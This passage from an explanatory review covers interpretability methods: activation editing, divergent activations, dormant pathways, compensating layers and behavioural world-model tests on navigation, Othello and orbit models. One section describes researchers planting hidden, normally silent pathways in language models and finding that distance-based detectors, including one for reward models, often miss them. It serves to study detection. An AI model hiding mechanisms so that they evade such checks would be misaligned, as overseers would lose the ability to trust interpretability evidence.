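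*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) examines whether edits of this kind also change related facts. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, it should also make him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The researchers assembled about 5,000 edits with implications like this one. The editing methods they tested did not consistently change the related facts. The much simpler approach of stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best.

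That order of success fits what Qin and colleagues found about prompts. A model that reads a new relation in its prompt stores it as a link and combines it with other links when a question requires it. A change to the weights, by contrast, takes effect only when the model's activations resemble the chosen key. A question that begins with Lily-Rose Depp may never produce the key for Jack Depp, in which case the edit has no effect. The model may also have stored some conclusions as separate facts, which the edit doesn't change.

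Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain compact principles that unify many facts, alongside memorised associations and simple heuristics. An edit to one mechanism may leave the others unchanged, which is a more general reason to expect such gaps. When an implication fails to follow from a weight edit, the model may lack the rule that connects the two facts, or it may have the rule but answer from a memorised association. The Texas experiment shows that at least one model can compute a capital from an edited state within a run, so the second explanation is credible for some failures.

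### Impossible states

These edits all create ordinary states (two empty beakers, Bob living in Paris, a cup on the left of a table), unlike forcing a door into the sky. To test whether a language model resists a state that its training excludes, an experimenter has to create such a state.

Qin and colleagues did so with family trees. In a transformer, attention retrieves information from earlier tokens through pairs of vectors. The *key* determines when the model consults a token, and the *value* is the information that token supplies. They found that models use different pairs to get from a name to a role in the family and from a role back to a name. Questions about Alice's daughter and Beth's mother therefore rely on different pairs, although they concern the same relation.

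The researchers replaced only the values that supply the name "Alice" for her role with those for "Daisy" from another prompt. The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but when asked for Beth's mother, it answered Daisy. If each person has one mother, no family tree fits both answers. Similar edits changed the answers in predictable ways in the other tasks and models.

The model gave a definite answer to each question, based on whichever part of the record the question reached, and did not correct the impossible state. This suggests that a model's answers about mothers and daughters normally agree because both come from the same text, not because a later step checks one against the other. The constraint that "mother of" and "daughter of" must agree seems to come from how the model builds its record, so an edit made afterwards can break it.

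Binding tags allow another kind of impossible record. Feng and Steinhardt gave two people nearly identical tags, so nothing distinguished whose country was whose. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the two. In a separate test, they replaced both a name and its country with a pair from another prompt, then asked about the person who was no longer in the record. The model's predictions were spread almost evenly over the possible answers. This edit left the model with no basis for an answer, and the result looks more like missing information than a rule that forbids something.

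Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a more extreme case. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the model called itself the bridge and mentioned its orange colour, towers and suspension cables, details that would be correct if it were the bridge. It no longer made its usual statement that it has no physical form.

When researchers have forced a language model into a state that makes no sense, the model has mostly continued from it. The church generator, by contrast, drew no door. The difference may come from the training data. Photographs don't show doors in the sky, but people write fiction, jokes, mistakes and lies. To predict text well, a model has to continue all of these, including a story in which a character is a bridge.

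The measurements may also miss objections to the edits. Qin and colleagues compared the probabilities of a few names as the next token, and Feng and Steinhardt scored which of the listed answers was most likely. Neither measure would show whether the model had become more likely to output an objection such as "that can't be right". The questions about Alice and Beth were also separate, so the model never had to give both answers together. Qin and colleagues note that when a model writes out its reasoning, the new text becomes part of the record it uses for later steps. A model that wrote down both relations might therefore output text pointing out the conflict, or might change one relation to fit the other.

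A closer counterpart to the door experiment would make the same edit in two stories, one where the result is possible and one where it is impossible. An experimenter could take the direction that puts an object inside a container and apply it to a ring and a jewellery box, then to a piano and the same box. If the model then described the ring as being in the box but moved the piano elsewhere, shrank it, or wrote that it couldn't fit, the difference would be evidence of a learned rule about size. If it described both in the same way, the direction would control where the model places objects in the story, but there would be no evidence that later parts of the network take into account whether they fit.

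## When a forced feature gives a misleading answer

Suppose the edit puts the ring in the jewellery box but fails with the piano. A learned rule about size would explain this, but so would a piano edit that was too weak, later layers that couldn't use the edit, or scoring that missed its effect. A successful edit can also mislead, because it can produce the expected output through a computation the model never performs on ordinary inputs.

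### Activations that no input produces

Many of these problems start with off-distribution activations. In a layer with only two units, for example, every state that an input can produce might lie in a disc of radius 1 around zero. The states (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) are both inside the disc, about 0.94 from its centre. Copying the second number of (0.5, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.5) gives (0.8, 0.8), which is about 1.13 from the centre. This state is outside the disc, so no input can produce it, even though each unit has the value 0.8 in one of the original states.

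This is a simple case of a result that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If experimenters copy single units between enough natural states, some of the resulting states must fall outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each unit can take any of its values regardless of the others. Door units and sky units can't fill a box if doors never occur in the sky, so the regularity being tested is one reason the test produces unnatural activations.

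Grant and colleagues looked for such divergence in three kinds of intervention on language models. The first added average differences between activations, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding tags. The second replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The third used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions along which copying activations from one run to another changes the output as a proposed algorithm requires. In all three, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other. Because the study covered one example of each method, it shows that divergence is easy to find, but not how often it occurs.

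Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. If *h* is the natural state, *v* the unnatural part of an edit and *W* the next layer's weights, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh whenever Wv = 0

The changes that satisfy Wv = 0 form the *null space* of *W*. Divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the edit changes only its size. But a change that never affects the output may still alter an intermediate layer, so it may not be harmless if the claim is about that layer.

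To show how divergence can do harm, they built a small circuit that sorts states into classes A and B. It receives four numbers (a, b, c, d) and computes three units, setting negative results to zero:

- unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2 = b − 0.5
- unit 3 = a + b − c − d

If the units add up to more than zero, the answer is A. Each class has two natural states. The edit subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

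| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. The second works through unit 1, which also identifies one of the natural A states. Someone who checked only the output would judge the two edits equally successful.

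Grant and colleagues note that the first edit stops working if one moves the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. The check is weaker evidence than this implies, because it would also reject the second edit, which worked through an ordinary unit. Moving either edited state this way leads to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the circuit gives that average a score of zero.

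An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, so a test in one context can miss them. In an extended version of the circuit, the first edit gives the answer A when a separate context signal is weak. When the signal is stronger, the answer changes to a third class, although a signal of that strength would not change the answer for a natural state.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by training DAS to keep edited activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In an artificial classification task, this cut their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, and the learned directions worked better on classes not used to train them. They caution that smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

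### The right output through the wrong mechanism

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted wrong mechanisms in four language models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

activation = max(0, u · x − b)

where *x* is the input to part of a later layer and *u* is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set *b* just above the highest value that u · x reaches on any of their test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and the model behaves as before, but an edit that pushes *x* far enough along *u* switches it on. To find out whether a successful edit depended on the planted units, they switched the units off and checked whether the answer changed back.

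The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Some planted pathways consisted of new units, and others drove existing neurons outside their usual range. In the hardest version, the signal was spread over 128 existing neurons, each of which stayed within its usual range, so only the combination was unnatural.

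One set of detectors measured how far the edited activation was from natural ones. Liu and Chen also developed a causal test, which repeats the edited run while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. The test measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears:

hidden-pathway contribution = (preference after the edit − preference with later neurons restricted) / typical natural preference

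A variant first replaces each later layer's activations with the closest match built from similar natural activations. The table shows how well the detectors identified successful edits that worked through the wrong mechanism. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each range covers all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their usual range | Every neuron stays in its usual range |
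|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Matching natural activations, then restricting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations did not reliably separate edits that worked through planted pathways from genuine successes. On the pronoun task it was misleading in every model, because the planted-pathway edits were usually closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training. It treats an edit as suspect if it has a large effect and lies far from natural activations. The library measures this with Mahalanobis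 distance, which accounts for how activations normally vary together, but that measure's scores in Liu and Chen's tests ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

The causal test's high scores in the middle column are partly a result of how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. For newly added units, restricting later neurons switches the pathway off, which is almost the definition itself. The right-hand column is more informative, and it shows that no detector was reliable across models and tasks.

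Edits found by optimisation were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in the altered models, 81 to 100% of its successes got most of their effect from the more visible kinds of planted pathway. On the "is" or "are" task, where GPT-2's natural signal is strong, the share in GPT-2 was at most 7%. DAS apparently uses whichever pathway is easiest. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

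The results were more reassuring in the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and Chen had barred from using the most obvious directions. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of its 154 successes showed such dependence. But when the same check was applied to models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of the visible kinds and at most 2.6% of the hardest kind. Ordinary edits therefore seem to rely very little on neurons outside their usual range, but the check could miss pathways that use only unnatural combinations, even if they are common.

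### Dormant pathways

Nobody has to plant a pathway for an edit to find one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three units. The network turns an input *x* into the state (x, 0, x), then computes

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 1 carries the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Unit 3 carries the input to the output.

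An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose an experimenter copies activations from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The difference of 4 in unit 1 becomes an increase of 2 in each of the two units. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run. The network therefore seems to store its input along this direction, but unit 3 still holds the old value of 1.

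Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the last word of sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John are at a store and John gives something, the answer is "Mary". The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first. Intervening on one such direction, in the multi-layer perceptron of layer 8, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. But replacing *all* of that perceptron's activations with those from the other run slightly increased the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

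Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They applied the same removal test to unit 3 of the small network, which is the right place to edit. Copying along unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5. After the removal step, the output reaches only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3 too.

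Wu and colleagues also point out that the perceptron edit changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three edits of this size could together change the answer.

The reply shows that the removal test isn't conclusive on its own. The comparison with the whole perceptron is harder to dismiss. If replacing everything in a component barely changes the output, but replacing one direction within it has a clear effect, the edit has probably separated things that normally occur together. Alternatively, the component might contain two real signals that cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely.

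The same mechanism can affect weight edits. Makelov and colleagues show that a rank-one edit can change the fact a model states by making a dormant direction influence its output, whether or not the edited layer stored the fact. A successful rank-one edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

### Later layers that compensate

An edit can also have little effect because the rest of the network compensates for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's top answer.

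In one example, disabling the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late perceptrons normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the edit. For edits to the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A feature may therefore enforce a rule on ordinary inputs even if the rule survives the feature's ablation. Compensation may also be one reason edits to Othello-GPT had to be repeated at several layers.

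Layers can counteract each other even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they scaled up the previous layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion, but it began to weaken once the contribution was more than twice its normal size. This may be why some steering experiments, such as the one that made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, need extreme strengths.

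The reversal is selective, since some directions were cancelled almost completely while others were strengthened. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. If they are right, a real prohibition could work this way. But the reversal happens at nearly every token, so an edit can shrink in the next layer without a rule having blocked it.

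### Mappings that can match anything

A different problem arises when researchers want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm. They look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then check that changing a variable has the same effect in both. For the sentence about Mary and John, one algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer.

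Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this check is uninformative if the mapping can be any reversible function, because under fairly mild assumptions a suitable mapping exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each output, every layer has some state that produces it.

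Their experiments went further than the proof by showing that a flexible mapping can fit even a network that can't solve the task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy for language models with random weights, while linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. The flexible mappings had evidently learned to compute the right answers themselves from the network's activations.

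Restricting the mapping to linear functions is therefore a sensible precaution. It may also miss little, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causally important variable in a non-linear form. Linear edits also worked about as well as non-linear ones in Othello-GPT. But linearity isn't enough, because the searches that found Liu and Chen's planted pathways were linear too. Researchers can also repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the mapping does equally well there, its success isn't evidence of what the network learned.

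### Telling a prohibition from a failed edit

When an edit works in one place and fails in another, four checks help show why. In the jewellery box example, the ring is the permitted case and the piano is the forbidden case. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Check | Learned prohibition | Edit too weak | Later layers can't read the edit | Measuring tool misses the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
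| Raise the strength in steps | Works for the ring, but not for the piano at any natural strength | Starts to work for the piano at a higher natural strength | Fails for both at every natural strength | The text changes but the score doesn't |
| Copy activations from a real example | Works for the ring but not for the piano | Works for both if the copied signal is stronger | Works for both if the original edit lacked something | The score also misses real examples of the result |
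| Make random edits of equal size | They have similar effects in both stories | They may have little effect in either story | They may affect later layers more than the intended edit does | They don't distinguish this case |
| Trace the effect through later layers | It fades only in the piano story | It starts small and stays small | It disappears early in both stories | It reaches the output |

The feature should be forced at several strengths that cover the range it reaches on real inputs. If a slightly stronger edit within that range puts the piano in the box, the first edit was too weak. Success at ten times the natural maximum would be much harder to interpret, because strong edits can switch on hidden pathways. In tests on two Pythia models, Liu and Chen applied directions learned before the pathways were planted, at up to four times the normal strength. On the pronoun task, 39 to 63%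 of the successes relied mostly on the more visible planted pathways.

Copying a complete activation from a real example keeps together features that normally occur together. In Liu and Chen's unmodified models, no successful edit of this kind depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. But a real activation can still be out of place in its new context, so the piano edit might fail only because the combination is unfamiliar. A useful comparison is an edit that is equally unfamiliar but possible, such as putting a thimble in a trumpet case. If the thimble edit works and the piano edit fails, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. If both fail, the experiment has not shown a rule about size.

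Random edits used for comparison should be the same size as the intended edit and use directions in which activations naturally vary. Otherwise the comparison may be too easy to pass. In GPT-2 Small's perceptrons, for example, the next weights discard at least three quarters of the dimensions, so most of a completely random edit has no effect. If random edits also fade faster in the piano story, that story dampens disturbances in general. If they change the output in the same way as the intended edit, the intended edit may have worked only by causing damage.

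**Tracing where the effect disappears.** The experimenter compares runs with and without the edit at every later layer, in both stories. In many language models, an edit's effect normally weakens somewhat in the next layer, so the important result is a difference between the stories. If the effect reaches the output but the score doesn't change, the measure may be too coarse. The effect of GPT-2's perceptron edit looks substantial when measured by the model's preference between two names and negligible when measured by the share of answers that change, so an experiment should report both.

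If the effect fades at one layer in the piano story but not in other stories, the experimenter can repeat the edit while holding that layer's output at its value from the unedited run. If the piano then goes into the box, the layer was actively blocking the edit. If it still doesn't, the layer may have failed to strengthen the signal, or another layer may have taken over the blocking. Holding several later layers fixed, one at a time and then together, would help distinguish these possibilities.

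## Testing learned rules on unfamiliar inputs

Behavioural tests vary a model's inputs rather than editing its activations directly. The experimenter chooses inputs for which a general rule and a narrower heuristic would lead to different outputs, then checks whether all the outputs fit one consistent set of rules. Unfamiliar inputs may still produce unusual activations, but only ones that a real input can produce.

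Checking one prediction at a time isn't enough to show that a model has learned the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. Suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high, and a program gives every column a probability of one seventh whatever the earlier moves. It predicts a legal move on more than 99% of boards, although it has no information about the board.

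### Two measures of consistency

Vafa and colleagues assume a world with a finite number of states, where each move from a given state leads to one definite next state. Two histories that reach the same state should allow the same continuations. If they reach different states, there should be at least one continuation that only one of them allows.

A tiny version of the game has two columns, each with room for three discs. The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave one disc in each column, so the same continuations are legal after both. The histories "1" and "2" lead to different boards, but a test of the next move alone would miss the difference because both columns are still open on each board. A longer test can detect it, since the continuation "1, 1, 1" is legal after "2" but would overfill the first column after "1".

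*Sequence compression* measures whether a model treats equivalent histories alike. For each pair of equivalent histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one history and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The model accepted a continuation if it gave every move in it a probability above 1%. The pair scored 1 if the model accepted all 30 continuations and 0 otherwise.

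*Sequence distinction* uses the shortest continuations that separate two states, such as "1, 1, 1" in the example. It has two parts:

recall = (separating continuations that the model accepts only after the correct history) / (all separating continuations)

precision = (continuations the model accepts after only one history, where the rules agree) / (all continuations the model accepts after only one history)

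The program that ignores the board would get a perfect compression score, since it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall would be zero.

### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route lists the starting intersection, the destination and a series of compass directions, one for each street taken. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One dataset contained the shortest route for each of 2.9 million real taxi trips. For a second, they added random traffic delays before computing the shortest routes. A third contained 91 million random walks.

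By the usual tests, all three models did very well. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The new measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
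| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's compression score depends heavily on the 1% threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity criticise as ad hoc. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% raises compression to 0.79 and leaves distinction recall at 0.97, while raising it to 10% reduces compression to 0.16. The other two models do badly at every threshold Vafa and colleagues tried, with distinction recall never above 0.34.

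The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and kept every intersection at its true location. Whenever a route used a street that doesn't exist, their program added a street up to half a mile long, choosing the one that made the most later turns possible. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they drew a second map from correct routes, with random turns changed to match the model's error rate. It looked much more like Manhattan.

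This comparison rules out isolated random errors, but a network can also represent the map accurately and track its own position incorrectly. Its wrong turns would then be valid at some other intersection, and the drawing would show them as false streets.

**Forced detours.** In the last test, the model gave directions one turn at a time, and the researchers sometimes replaced its choice with either a random legal turn or the legal turn it ranked lowest. They made sure the destination could still be reached. Quanta Magazine's report of blocked streets appears to refer to this test, though the researchers didn't close any streets. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

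| Training routes | Substitute turn | No overrides | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest | Lowest-ranked | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with delays | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with delays | Lowest-ranked | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

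The shortest routes averaged about 40 turns, so overriding 1% of turns would affect roughly a third of the routes. The model trained on these routes failed on about a third, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. Its training data contained no routes that went the wrong way and recovered. Random walks do this constantly, so the random-walk model was trained on many detours.

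### A wrong map or a lost place

*World Modeling in Transformers* examines the random-walk model internally and concludes that its map is accurate. The researchers found a direction in activation space for each intersection. When they added one of these directions and then gave the model a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. They also changed the model's recorded position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94.0% of intersections, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

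They trace the errors to the model losing track of its position. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, a different intersection can become the most active, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not at the true intersection. This happens mostly when the model has made at least 60 turns and is at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary routes. In a test like the one that produced the strange map, they make up 5.4% of routes but account for 57.4% of illegal turns.

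The compression score, too, can be low because the model stops tracking its location correctly later in a long continuation, even if it treated the two histories alike at first. In all 146 pairs of histories that the researchers inspected, the model's activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both histories, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

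Adding the correct intersection's direction after every turn raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate under heavy detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support the explanation that the model loses track of its location, but more than a quarter of the detoured routes still failed. Either the correction was too crude or the model has other problems too.

The defence also covers only the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest routes, the same position edit worked for 15% and 17% of intersections. Poor directions may partly explain these failures, since the directions also identified the current intersection badly. All three models had scored similarly on Vafa and colleagues' probe, from 0.91 to 0.99, so here the edits would have been a much better warning.

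Later work has tried to improve the scores by changing what the model learns to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when a model predicts several turns at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also applies the taxi test to models that predict their own next internal state. *World Modeling in Transformers* found that this method raised success under detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%, far less than the difference between random walks and shortest routes.

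### Othello games with replaced moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the championship version of Othello-GPT and the random-game version, which they call synthetic. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. The table shows the percentage of games that stayed legal when the researchers replaced some of the model's moves.

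| Moves replaced | Championship, random substitute | Synthetic, random substitute | Championship, lowest-ranked substitute | Synthetic, lowest-ranked substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 99 | 70 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 97 | 1 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 97 | 1 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 99 | 0 | 97 |

The championship model didn't learn a rule that works on any board. But the test was far more familiar to the synthetic model, because a game with random substitutions still looks like the games it trained on. Random games also give better information about legality, because championship games rarely include bad but legal moves. The championship model had far fewer games to learn from, too.

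The championship model's compression score may be too low. Chess models estimate players' skill from their moves, and an Othello model trained on human games might do something similar. If so, two histories that reach the same board could justify different predictions about the players' next moves, and the test would count that difference as an error.

Training on random games does not always work better than training on human games. Balogh and Jelasity trained one chess model on 10 million random games and another on human games. When the models started from familiar openings against an opponent that chose random legal moves, the random-game model made an illegal move in 67.3% of games, compared with 10.7% for the human-game model. Even when it started after 60 random moves, the human-game model failed in less than 67.3% of games. Ten million random games may cover too little of chess, which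 has many more possible positions than Othello.

The same study suggests that a model's ability to handle detours is fairly weak evidence that it has learned a sound rule. Against the model trained on random games, an opponent that always played the model's lowest-ranked legal move caused an illegal reply in 51.6% of games, a lower rate than the random opponent's. An opponent that chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply succeeded in 97.2% of games. Many of the chess models also became unreliable once games passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data.

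A successful board edit would have shown how a model uses its board, but not whether it can work out the board from an unusual history, which is what a detour tests. The random-walk model in Manhattan passed this kind of edit test for 94% of intersections but still failed under heavy detours. Failed edits would have been more informative. Karvonen noted that board edits had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games. Position edits also mostly failed in the Manhattan models that could not cope with detours.

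### Adapting a model to a new task

A model may predict very well on its original task and still rely on rules too narrow to be useful for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how models extrapolate after a small amount of training on a new task.

For Othello, they assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and its labels for different boards should be unrelated. The researchers measured

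same-state score = P(same label | same board)

different-state score = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

and rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9% of its top moves were legal. On a much simpler task, tracking a position on a line with five places, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

These scores are hard to interpret, because a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same test. Yet Othello training did help when the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to say which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, and the other was right 75.4% of the time.

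Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores learn such questions better. They combine the two scores by dividing the first by one minus the second, and give correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three questions, without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating the correlations from their published results shows that all three are negative, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. An untrained recurrent network with an extreme score accounts for much of this. Even allowing for that network, the Othello scores are poor evidence about how useful a model's record of the board is.

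### Predicting orbits without learning forces

The orbit experiment compares the model with a known physical law. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, while Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses *m₁* and *m₂* and the distance *r*:

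F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To see which kind of description the model relied on, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions elsewhere were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers instead gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

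That comparison shows that the search can find the law, but the simple method had a large advantage because it received the relevant quantities directly, while the transformer had to extract them from a long list of positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the problem was how the transformer received those positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. These tokens start with unrelated vectors, so the model has to learn which intervals are neighbours. In the trained model, a linear probe recovered a token's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise to compute distances well.

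Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make long predictions stable. What the models represented depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The 100-position model also predicted orbits more accurately, so next-position training did little to move it from ellipses to forces.

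This is good evidence that the original failure was not inevitable for a transformer. But Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not repeat the adaptation test. Their simulated worlds also had a single planet and a fixed gravitational strength, so force depended only on the planet's position. Their results therefore don't show that a transformer would learn how force depends on mass.

### Coarser states and the effects of fine-tuning

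The ellipse is a state that is good enough for the original task but not for every new one. Vafa and colleagues found another in Othello. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. In the labelling test, the transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. The other four architectures showed the same pattern, which suggests that the models extrapolate partly based on which moves are legal.

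A model could still represent the full board. The random-walk model in Manhattan also gives similar activations to intersections with the same legal turns, but those activations identify the exact intersection almost perfectly. *World Modeling in Transformers* argues that this grouping is useful because confusing two such intersections usually doesn't produce an illegal turn. With only 100 labelled examples, fine-tuning may pick up the large differences between groups and miss the smaller ones within them. In Vafa and colleagues' own tests, raising the number of examples from 10 to 500 increased the transformer's different-state score from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its same-state score from 0.86 to 0.58. The scores therefore depend on the fine-tuning as well as the original model.

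*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that a model with a good internal map can fail to use it when learning about new places through fine-tuning. Park trained a small transformer on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as finding distances and angles, without giving it their coordinates. A recognisable world map appeared in its activations. He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning on one task at a time. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

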